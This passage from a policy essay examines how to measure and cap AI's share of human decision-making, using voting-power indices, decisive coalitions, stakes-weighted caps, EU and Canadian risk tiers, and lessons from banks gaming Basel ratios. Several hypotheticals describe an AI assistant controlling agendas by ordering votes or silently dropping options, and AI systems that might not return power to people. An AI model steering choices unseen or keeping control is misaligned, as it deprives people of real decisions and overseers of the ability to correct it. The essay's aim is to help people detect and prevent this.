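| A and B | 98 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| B and C | 51 | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

Each shareholder is critical twice, out of six times in total, so each has an index of one third. C has as much voting power as A with about one twenty-fifth of the votes.

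Small changes in votes can also cause large changes in power. Suppose that A is an AI system that votes on behalf of an investment fund, and that it gains votes from B one percentage point at a time.

| Votes of A, B and C | Power of A | Power of B | Power of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50, 48, 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 51, 47, 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a 49 percent share, the AI system has the same power as each of the two people, but with 51 percent it can ignore them both. Capping its share at 50 percent would keep it just short of complete control, but would still leave it with three times the power of either person.

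Banzhaf's example was the 1964 county board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A measure needed a majority of 58 to pass, so any two of the top three members could pass one. The other three could not affect any outcome, even though one of them, the member for North Hempstead, had 21 of the 115 votes, or 18 percent.

The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, but real voters have allies and opponents, and two AI systems built on the same model may agree almost every time. It also covers only formal votes, and most decisions in firms and governments are made without one.

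### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux try to extend this kind of analysis to human agency in general. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. It centers on that theory's concept of a decisive coalition, a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The smallest possible one has a single member, whom *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on combining agents' beliefs, describes as a dictator.

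Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- The distribution of decisive coalitions, or how decision-making power is spread over possible groups.
- The size of minimal coalitions, or how few participants can settle a matter.
- The composition of minimal coalitions, or how many of those participants are people and how many are AI systems.

In the shareholder example, these metrics show changes in control that the AI system's percentage of the votes does not show by itself. When the AI system holds 49 percent, there are three minimal coalitions of two members each, including an entirely human one, B with C. With 50 percent, only two minimal coalitions remain and the AI system belongs to both, so the two people can no longer pass anything without it. With 51 percent, the only minimal coalition is the AI system by itself.

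That last case matches what Moon and Boudreaux call the end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says people might never recover from it because the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use that power, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

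These reasons go beyond the mathematics of coalitions, which describes who can decide now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses an index from 0 to 1 as shorthand for people's effective influence at a given time, and treats the permanent loss of that influence as a separate event with its own probability. A country could have a low score but a good chance of recovery if, for instance, it had automated its tax office and kept the staff.

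Having only one minimal coalition is also not alarming in itself, but the warning sign would be a change in who belongs to it. Suppose a ministry can launch a grant scheme only if the minister, the finance office and the legal office all agree. These three form the only minimal coalition, and the ministry may have worked that way for decades.

### Three ways of losing influence

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. A nine-person committee that decides by majority can illustrate all three.

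The first pathway is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions. If AI does so much of the preparatory work that the organization cuts the committee to three members, two people can decide what used to take five. No AI system has a vote, so an auditor who counted only votes would put AI's share of decisions at zero.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that make decisions. Suppose they take four of the nine seats in a group, which gives them 44 percent of the votes. The five people can still outvote them. But if the four systems run on the same model and always agree, they are effectively one voter with four votes and need only one person's support for a majority. The four systems then hold 75 percent of the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index, and each person holds 5 percent.

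The last pathway, AI agenda control, needs no AI votes at all. AI shapes which options people get to choose from. Suppose that three managers have to pick one of three projects, and rank them as follows:

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge | Tunnel | Ferry |
| 2 | Tunnel | Ferry | Bridge |
| 3 | Ferry | Bridge | Tunnel |

A majority of the managers prefers the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ferry, and the ferry to the bridge. If an AI assistant schedules two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, it can produce any of the three results by choosing which pair goes first, as long as the managers vote for what they prefer. The bridge wins if the first vote is between the tunnel and the ferry, and the ferry wins if the first vote is between the bridge and the tunnel.

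An assistant that draws up the shortlist can influence the decision even more simply, by leaving a project out. Boudreaux tells RAND that this would be practically invisible, since people would never learn of the options that AI had excluded. A count of votes would not reveal it either, because all three managers are human, any two of them form a minimal coalition, and AI's share of the votes is zero. An auditor could detect this agenda control only by treating the choice of options as part of the decision and including whoever chooses them in the coalition.

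### Participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions, in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary with how much legitimacy each area requires and how easily people could reverse a decision.

Unlike a share cap, a threshold of this kind applies to the rules for reaching a decision. On the nine-member committee, the smallest number of people in any decisive coalition is the majority needed minus the number of AI seats, which is five minus four, or one, when AI holds four seats. A rule that every decisive coalition must include at least one person would therefore let the AI systems keep their 75 percent of the power. Requiring at least three people would mean either limiting AI to two seats or raising the majority needed to seven.

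A requirement that several people approve a decision does not weaken as the volume of automated work grows. If three people must agree before a power company disconnects a city, that rule still applies whether AI makes a thousand or a billion other decisions that day. But the requirement guarantees only that people are present, and three people who approve whatever the AI system recommends would satisfy it.

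### Measuring a coalition in a firm or ministry

An auditor can work out the minimal coalitions of a board or committee from its written voting rules. Most organizations also have rules on who must sign what. At the ministry, the auditor could use these to identify the three offices whose consent a grant scheme needs. If the legal office then delegated its approval to an AI system, the auditor would record that the coalition had changed from three people to two people and one AI system. The AI system could block any scheme but could not launch one on its own, so the auditor should record vetoes separately from the power to act.

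It is much harder to find out who decides in practice. Records show who agreed with a decision, but whether a coalition was decisive depends on what would have happened if others had disagreed. A finance office, for example, may never reject a scheme because colleagues drop the ones it would dislike, and its record would look like that of an office with no influence. There are also too many possible coalitions to test, since ten participants can form 1,023 different groups and twenty can form more than a million.

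The insurer could answer narrower questions with experiments, giving its reviewers closed claims and varying what the AI recommends. Suppose reviewers pay 80 percent of the claims when they see no recommendation, but only 30 percent of the same claims when the AI recommends refusal. The recommendation would then have changed the outcome for at least half of the claims, even though the company's rules give the AI no vote. The formal definition of a decisive coalition is all or nothing, so the auditor would still need to choose a cutoff for when the AI counts as a member. The CJEU's reasoning about credit scores leaves a similar cutoff undefined.

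Agenda control requires different evidence. The ministry would have to keep the options its AI tools discarded and occasionally ask officials to list their own options before seeing the AI's. Boudreaux does something similar. He told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before consulting a model because he tends to accept what it gives him.

Repeating all this for every type of decision would be expensive. Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. His team is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Developers already test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but have had no comparable test for this risk.

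Moon and Boudreaux also want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. If a small claim takes a tenth as long as a large one, the insurer's reviewers could settle roughly 50,000 small claims a month by dropping their 5,000 large ones. That is barely half of the small claims that AI now settles, so the insurer would have to hire more reviewers to handle the rest.

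## Weighting decisions by what is at stake

The same swap would let the insurer comply with a 50 percent cap on AI's share of decisions without hiring anyone. AI would decide 45,000 small claims and all 5,000 large ones, so its share of the claims would fall from 95 to 50 percent, but its share of the money would rise from 38 to 80 percent.

A cap that counts every decision equally encourages firms to give people the trivial cases. A regulator could counter this by giving consequential decisions more weight.

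### The weighted share

If each decision has a weight, then

weighted share = total weight of the decisions AI makes ÷ total weight of all decisions.

For the insurer, the weighted share is 95 percent when every weight is 1 and 38 percent when each claim is weighted by its dollar value.

AI settles 19 small claims for each large claim that the insurer's staff settle. If the average large claim is given *r* times the weight of the average small one, AI's weighted share is 19 ÷ (19 + *r*), and the insurer meets a 50 percent cap only if *r* is at least 19. When claims are weighted by dollar value, *r* is 31, so AI's share is 38 percent and the insurer meets the cap.

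Dollar amounts are easy to audit, but $400 matters more to some customers than to others. To reflect hardship, the regulator could divide each claim by the customer's monthly income. Suppose customers with small claims earn $4,000 a month and those with large claims earn $8,000. A small claim then equals a tenth of a month's income, and a large one equals about one and a half months' income. By this measure, AI's share is 55 percent.

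Weighting by reversibility could raise the share further. A customer who loses $12,400 will probably appeal, while one who loses $400 may give up, so mistakes on small claims may more often be permanent. Suppose half of the large decisions but only a tenth of the small ones are realistically reversible, and a permanent decision counts ten times as much as a reversible one.

| Weight | Average small claim | Average large claim | AI's share |
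|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Dollars | 400 | 12,400 | 38% |
| Months of income | 0.1 | 1.55 | 55% |
| Permanence | 9.1 | 5.5 | 97% |

The insurer would meet a 50 percent cap under the dollar weights and exceed it under the other three. Bank regulators, who give riskier loans a higher weight, can express what they worry about in money. But a regulator of claims would have to decide how many dollars a given hardship is worth, which is a political judgment.

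### When a few claims dominate

Under dollar weights, a few decisions can determine whether a firm complies. Suppose ten of the 5,000 large claims average $2 million each. Moving only those ten to AI would raise its share of the claims from 95 to 95.01 percent, but its share of the money from 38 to 58 percent. The weighted cap would therefore prevent the move, even though it would barely change the share that a raw cap limits.

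But one large human decision can also allow much more automation. If a factory burns down and reviewers settle a $62 million claim, the month's total rises to $162 million and AI's share drops to 23 percent. Under a 50 percent cap, the insurer could then give AI another $43 million of claims, more than two thirds of its usual large ones, even though the fire is unrelated to them.

The regulator could limit these swings by counting any claim above $50,000 as $50,000. If only the ten biggest claims exceed that amount, AI's share in an ordinary month would be 47 percent, and giving AI all ten would raise its share to only 48 percent. But the insurer could then automate its ten most important decisions and stay within the cap. Separate caps for different sizes of claim would avoid both problems, although the insurer might split a claim in two to keep it in a lower band.

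### Stakes known only afterwards

The insurer has to assign each claim to AI or a reviewer before it knows the decision's consequences. A $400 claim for a damp ceiling may be the first sign of a failing roof. Suppose one small claim in a thousand involves a hidden problem like this, and each puts $100,000 at stake for the customer on top of the claim. These 95 claims would add $9.5 million to the weight of AI's decisions and raise its share from 38 to 43 percent.

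Nobody can pick out the 95 claims in advance, but an actuary who knows how common they are can add $100 to the weight of every small claim, which gives the same total. Weights set beforehand can be right on average but wrong for almost every case. They are least reliable for new products, which have no claims record to learn from.

Weights set after a decision use better information, but by then it is too late to change who made the decision. The weights can also depend on what was decided. If the regulator weights claims by the amount paid, a refused claim has a weight of zero, so an AI system that refused every claim would have a zero share of the weighted decisions. The amount claimed is a safer basis, even though some customers exaggerate.

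A regulator could combine the two by fixing the weights before each year starts and revising them using a sample of closed claims, including refusals. Someone other than the insurer should do the sampling. A model that sorted the claims into small and large would also have a form of agenda control.

### The EU's high-risk list

Existing schemes sort automated decisions by stakes but do not give each decision a weight. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which Lehtmets (2026) gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

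The rules for Annex III uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Annex III date from August 2, 2026, the National Law Review reports. The amendment did not change the list of uses, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

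When a system is classed as high-risk, the company that supplies it and the organization that uses it both have obligations, including requirements for human oversight. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes this oversight as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decisions.

The Act classifies whole systems by their intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this purpose depends on what the supplier writes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in the small print while promoting them elsewhere.

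Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), for example, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, but one that only schedules interviews is exempt.

None of the invented insurer's claims would count as high-risk under this draft, whatever their value. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the European Commission reads it as excluding car and home insurance. The Commission also excludes the handling of health insurance claims, though it accepts that the outcome may affect what customers get from their insurance. A patient may care far more about a refused claim for surgery than about a slightly higher premium, so the high-risk list is only a rough guide to what is at stake in a particular case.

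### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government scores each system before using it. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels. The table combines the score range for each level with requirements from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in 2025.

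| Level | Score | Typical effects | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person | Deputy head of the department |
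| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. From level II they must tell people that a decision involves automation, and staff training increases with each level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the later amendment, proposed requiring an assistant deputy minister's approval even at levels I and II. It would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, which is the kind of evidence a regulator would need to correct weights afterwards.

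The Canadian score measures more than stakes. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when its department knows less about it.

Good safeguards can also reduce the score by 15 percent. If the level is based on the reduced score, a system with 95 points would drop from 56 to 48 percent and therefore from level III to level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

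One Canadian federal tool, which helps prioritize claims, scored 30 points, which put it at level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. It needed no peer review and no notice to clients. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers decisions by federal departments that affect people's rights, privileges or interests, but not decisions by private insurers. It applies even where an officer makes the final decision and the system only summarizes the file, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

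Both schemes set tiers rather than caps. A Canadian department could automate ten level I decisions or ten million under the same requirements, though the Government of Canada suggests reviewing the assessment more often when volumes are high. Levels III and IV forbid machines from making the final decision, which amounts to capping their share of that step at zero, but don't limit how much of the preceding work AI does. The EU list also sets no maximum number of high-risk decisions.

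A regulator couldn't simply turn the levels into weights, because they show which decisions matter more but not by how much. Suppose the insurer's small claims were at level I and its large ones at level II. AI's weighted share would be 66 percent if a level II decision counted ten times as much as a level I decision, and 16 percent if it counted a hundred times as much.

### Small decisions that fail together

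Weighting each claim separately ignores the possibility that many will go wrong for the same reason. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed this danger, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they argued that institutions that all use the same model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

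Suppose each of the insurer's small claims has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly refused. If the errors are independent, the model will wrongly refuse about 950 claims a month, and nearly always between 850 and 1,050. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the model will make none in 99 months out of 100, on average, and will wrongly refuse all 95,000 claims in the other month. The long-run average is still 950 a month, but the bad month costs customers $38 million, 19 times the value of one of the $2 million claims that the insurer has people decide.

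Real systems fall somewhere in between. With *n* decisions, an error probability *p* and a correlation ρ between any two errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors, a measure of how far it usually strays from the average, is

√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ] ).

For the small claims, this rises from about 31 when ρ is zero to 946 when ρ is 0.01. With so many claims, even a weak tendency to fail together makes bad months much worse. AI's weighted share is 38 percent in all these cases.

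Monoculture may still be less harmful than this suggests. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That argument doesn't apply to insurance, because an insurer has no fixed number of claims to pay and a faulty model can reject them all.

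They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm, and that point does apply here. The insurer could fix its model once and rerun every affected claim, but it might have to investigate each of 25 reviewers separately if they had different bad habits.

A regulator could account for shared errors by giving the model a separate weight, added to the weights of its cases. A natural choice is the total value of the claims it could get wrong before anyone noticed. Suppose a software update makes the insurer's model misread one clause and refuse every hail claim. Hail claims are a fifth of all small claims, so in a month the model would wrongly refuse 19,000 claims worth $7.6 million in total. Each refusal would still have a weight of $400, too little to attract attention, and AI's weighted share would stay at 38 percent.

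If the insurer audited the model monthly, the model's own weight would be $38 million, so the update would need the same scrutiny as a $38 million claim before the insurer installed it. Daily audits would reduce the weight to about $1.3 million. Catching the hail error within a day would limit it to roughly 630 customers instead of 19,000.

This weight doesn't fit well into the share formula, because the result depends on who decided to install the update. If the regulator counts that as an AI decision worth $38 million, AI's share rises to 55 percent. If a director approved the update and the regulator counts the decision as human, AI's share falls to 28 percent.

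A separate limit would be clearer, such as a rule that no model may settle more than $10 million of claims between audits. The insurer could comply by auditing weekly or by dividing the small claims equally among four models.

Using four models would help only if they made different mistakes. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that outcomes can converge even when systems share only some components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same concern about products built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses. The regulator could test for shared mistakes by giving all four models the same closed claims and checking how often they were wrong about the same ones. If their errors mostly coincided, the regulator should treat them as one model and apply the $10 million limit to their combined total.

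## How banks and traders respond to ratio limits

Bank regulators have limited a weighted ratio since 1988, when the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on its first capital rules. Economists have studied in detail how banks respond, including what happened when regulators let banks calculate the weights themselves.

### The capital ratio

A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts. When borrowers default, the bank's owners bear the loss first, and depositors are at risk only once the capital has run out. Regulators therefore set a minimum for

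capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight and adds up the results. Under the 1988 Basel I rules, the weight was 0 percent for cash, 50 percent for home loans and 100 percent for ordinary loans to companies. The minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets was 8 percent, so a bank could have at most $12.50 of risk-weighted assets per dollar of capital. A limit on AI agents per overseer similarly caps one quantity relative to another.

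Suppose a bank has $100 million in cash, $400 million in home loans and $500 million in company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are $700 million. It has $49 million of capital, so its capital ratio is 7 percent and it has to act.

| What the bank does | Capital | Total assets | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Capital ÷ total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $49m | $1,000m | $700m | 7.0% | 4.9% |
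| Raises $7m from its owners and repays debt | $56m | $1,000m | $700m | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Sells $87.5m of company loans and repays debt | $49m | $912.5m | $612.5m | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Lowers the weight on company loans to 82.5% | $49m | $1,000m | $612.5m | 8.0% | 4.9% |

Raising capital or selling loans makes the bank safer. Lowering the risk weight on its loans leaves its loans, debts and cushion against losses unchanged. That may be justified if the old weight was too high, but otherwise the bank has improved only its reported capital ratio.

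Basel I's fixed weights gave banks a reason to lend to struggling companies, because those loans earned more interest than loans to solid companies and required no more capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks calculate weights using their own models if supervisors approved the models. The most important input is the bank's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default within a year.

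### Different estimates for the same borrower

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether German banks' estimates became less accurate once those estimates determined how much capital a bank needed. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under internal models and others still under fixed weights.

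Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each system. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only one of them needed less capital if its estimate was low. That bank's estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower on average, which reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The loans under the new system were no safer. Their losses and interest rates were similar or higher, so the banks seem to have known about risks that their reported estimates left out. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, the loans under internal models would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more. The recession of 2009 can't fully explain the low estimates, because the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans in this way.

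When an existing loan moved to the new system, its default estimate did not change significantly, so banks don't appear to have lowered the estimates for loans already on their books. The underestimation was worst for new loans. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that staff became less willing to record bad news about a borrower, such as weak management, once doing so raised the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues liken the result to Goodhart's law and stress that they are not alleging fraud.

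In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Banks with less capital reported less risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a loan's probability of default was 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the gap in these estimates between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

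The pattern also held within individual banks, whose estimates tended to be lower when their own capital was lower. This makes it less likely that banks with little capital are just more optimistic. The pattern was stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. The low-capital banks' estimates were also a poorer guide to the interest rates they charged, which suggests that the banks were leaving out information they had.

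The problem may not be industry-wide. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found large differences between nine big US banks' risk estimates, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low.

### Gaming or better measurement?

When risk weights fall after a bank adopts its own models, the bank may have moved into safer loans, the old weights may have been too high, or the new models may contain honest mistakes. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tried to separate these innocent explanations from deliberate gaming, using data on 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010.

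After supervisors approved banks' models, the banks' risk-weighted assets fell from an average of 51.5 percent of total assets to 48.6 percent. With capital unchanged, this raises the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 percent. The fall was concentrated among banks with little capital. It was smaller where external audits were stricter and larger in countries where supervisors had many such banks to watch. Honest modeling mistakes do not easily explain this last difference, because they should not depend on how busy the supervisor is.

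Some of the banks later went bankrupt or needed a rescue, a forced merger or nationalization. Before this happened, reported risk rose, as one would expect, at the banks that were not using their own models, but it fell at weakly capitalized banks that were.

The evidence is weakest on whether banks had moved into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loans each bank held, they had only 148 observations left and the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect remained for weakly capitalized banks, which had the strongest incentive to game the ratio.

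### Shrinking for the reporting date

If regulators measure a ratio on a known date, a bank can also comply by shrinking for a few days. One easy way is to cut repos, short-term loans in which a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, tracks the repos of 36 large euro area banks day by day from 2016 to 2021. The banks reduced them by about 12.5 percent, or €66 billion, before the end of each quarter, and by up to 25 percent, or €132 billion, before the end of the year.

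The timing is hard to explain by holidays or a lack of lenders. Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Banks cut back on each type of loan once a new one would still have been on their books at the reporting date.

The year-end cuts are deeper partly because of a separate rule, a capital surcharge for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. The Basel Committee's method scores each bank on year-end data and sorts the banks into bands. A bank that moves up a band must hold extra capital equal to 0.5 to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, so a bank just above a boundary has a strong reason to shrink in December.

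Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared 70 large banks before and after the G-SIB surcharge took effect in 2016. The banks near a boundary had behaved like the others before 2016, but afterwards they cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The surcharge explained about half of the year-end fall in derivatives, around €30 trillion in face value, even though derivatives make up less than 7 percent of a bank's score.

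Using averages instead of snapshots helps. Naylor and colleagues cite research on the repo market, where EU banks could calculate one of their ratios from quarter-end figures but banks in some other countries had to use daily averages. The EU banks pulled out of the market significantly more at quarter-end than the others did. In 2019 the Basel Committee began asking banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions. It has since proposed annual averages for the surcharge score, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*.

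### A cruder second ratio

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added two safeguards against low risk weights. The first is the leverage ratio, which is roughly capital divided by total assets, with no risk weights. The last column of the table above shows this ratio. If the invented bank also had to keep it at 5 percent or more, the bank could comply by raising capital or selling loans, but not by lowering its risk weights.

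The other safeguard is the output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what the regulators' standard weights would give, so the floor stops only reductions of more than 27.5 percent. For the invented bank, the floor is 72.5 percent of $700 million, or $507.5 million, which would allow its reduction to $612.5 million.

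Countries have been slow to adopt these reforms. The floor was due to start in January 2023 and phase in over five years. By May 2025 about 70 percent of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had adopted the standards or were about to, but Britain had delayed its version to January 1, 2027, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. The American version was still a proposal in May 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Bank Deregulation Primer* (2026).

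Some critics would rely mainly on the simple ratio. The best known is Andrew Haldane, formerly of the Bank of England, who estimated that Basel II had about 200,000 risk categories. He argued that complicated rules can work worse than simple ones when the future is very uncertain. Regulators have seen few banking crises, so they have little data to check thousands of model settings. Simple rules also give banks fewer settings to adjust in their own favor.

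The usual reply is that an unweighted ratio rewards risk-taking. Under a 5 percent leverage ratio, $100 million of government bonds and $100 million of risky loans both require $5 million of capital. If the bonds pay 3 percent and the loans pay 8 percent, the bank earns 60 cents a year per dollar of capital on the bonds and $1.60 on the loans, before defaults and other costs. US regulators gave a similar reason for changing the leverage rules for the largest banks in November 2025. They wanted the ratio to act as a backstop without discouraging low-risk activities such as trading government bonds, according to Mondo Visione's *US Federal Bank Regulatory Agencies Issue Final Rule* (2025).

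Some evidence supports using both ratios. In an earlier version of their study, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failures better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the unweighted ratio was more reliable when that risk was high.

But banks can game a simple ratio too. Bassi and colleagues found that banks with low leverage ratios cut their repos the most, and found no similar pattern for the risk-weighted ratio. The cash a bank borrows through a repo has a risk weight of zero, so it increases total assets but not risk-weighted assets.

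### Order-to-trade ratios

Some stock exchanges apply an order-to-trade ratio to automated trading. The ratio divides the number of orders a trader sends, including changes and cancellations, by the number of trades that result. High-frequency traders use algorithms that place, change and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and most of these orders never lead to a trade. Everyone connected to the exchange needs faster computers and connections to keep up with these messages.

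In September 2012 the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging traders who sent more than 70 orders per executed order in a month. The fee was 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each order above that number. A trader with 1,000 executed orders and 100,000 orders that counted toward the ratio would pay for 30,000, a total of 1,500 kroner, or roughly $260 at the time. This was a charge rather than a cap, because traders could exceed the ratio if they paid.

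The exchange left out of its order count any order that stayed unchanged for more than a second, and any change that improved the price or the quantity on offer. It did count orders that a trader canceled within a second. For the other side of the ratio, it counted only executed orders worth at least 500 kroner, so traders could not improve their ratio with many small trades.

These exemptions were meant to protect market makers, who offer to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earn the difference, called the spread. Other investors rely on market makers to trade quickly. When a share price moves, a market maker has to change both offers, but one of the changes is an improvement and doesn't count.

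Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders responded. They compared each trader's ratio in each stock in May 2012, when the exchange announced the fee, with the ratio in September. Ratios that had been above 50 fell by 36 percent on average. Those that had been below 50 rose by 54 percent on average, although the median change was zero. Some of this may be chance, since traders with an unusually high ratio in one month tend to have a lower one later anyway. Jørgensen and colleagues also reported in a 2016 draft that traders increased their average order size.

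The fee did not clearly harm the market. Compared with other stocks in Oslo, the stocks most likely to be affected showed no significant change in spreads, price swings or the amount on offer at the best prices. There was also no sign that Oslo had become less important than rival exchanges in setting prices.

Similar measures elsewhere had worse results. Italy charged for ratios above 100, calculated daily and without Oslo's exemptions, and spreads rose by 15 percent. In Canada, the market regulator started basing its surveillance fee on messages as well as trades, and spreads rose by 9 percent as market makers pulled back. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the design of Oslo's fee. That is plausible, but a comparison of three countries with different markets is weak evidence, and Oslo's fee may also have been too small to drive anyone away.

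The Oslo exchange had an advantage over bank regulators because it receives every order and can count them itself, so traders could affect the count only by changing what they did. Even exploiting the rule could be harmless, since an algorithm could avoid the fee by leaving each order in place for just over a second, which is what the exchange wanted.

### Lessons for limits on AI

A cap based on stakes weights would share Basel II's weakness if firms calculated the weights themselves. Suppose the invented insurer scores claims with its own model, and its scores for small claims gradually drift 25 percent lower, about the size of the gap in Germany. AI's weighted share would fall from 38 to 31 percent even though AI settled the same claims. Prosecuting fraud might not prevent this, since the drift could come from many small choices that each seem reasonable. A regulator could instead ask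 several insurers to score the same sample of claims and look for firms whose scores are consistently low, much as Plosser and Santos did with loans.

Checking an insurer's weights would still be harder than checking a bank's. Defaults eventually show whether a bank's estimates were too low, but a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal may leave no sign that anything important was at stake.

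Checking automation limits by snapshot would encourage firms to trim too. Suppose the regulator caps AI at 50 percent of claims but checks only the last week of each quarter. In a normal week, AI settles 23,750 small claims and reviewers settle 1,250 large ones. The insurer could comply by letting AI settle just 1,250 small claims that week and making the other 22,500 customers wait until the next. Averaging over the whole year would remove this incentive and should cost little, because the insurer's software already records every settlement.

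A crude second limit, on the number of claims, could also help. If the insurer's model scored claims low enough, a weighted cap would let the insurer hand thousands of large claims to AI. A cap of 96 percent of claims by number would stop the insurer after 1,000, whatever the scores. The regulator would still need the weighted cap to keep the insurer from choosing the most important claims as those 1,000.

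The comparison with banks fails in one important way, because capital absorbs losses without anyone having to act. If borrowers default on $10 million of loans, the invented bank's capital falls from $49 million to $39 million and its depositors lose nothing. The same capital covers losses on any of the loans.

Overseers provide protection only if they act. If a software update makes the insurer's model refuse valid hail claims, its 25 reviewers don't help customers until one with the authority to stop the model notices the pattern and works out the cause. A reviewer who is busy with one claim also can't look at another. So while an accurately measured capital ratio of 8 percent means that the cushion exists, a ratio of 20 agents per reviewer can be accurate without anyone controlling the agents.

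## Counting AI agents per responsible person

A cap on AI agents per person depends on how "agent" is defined, whereas a bank's capital is at least measured in dollars. Software can also copy, pause or delete an agent in seconds, so the number can change quickly.

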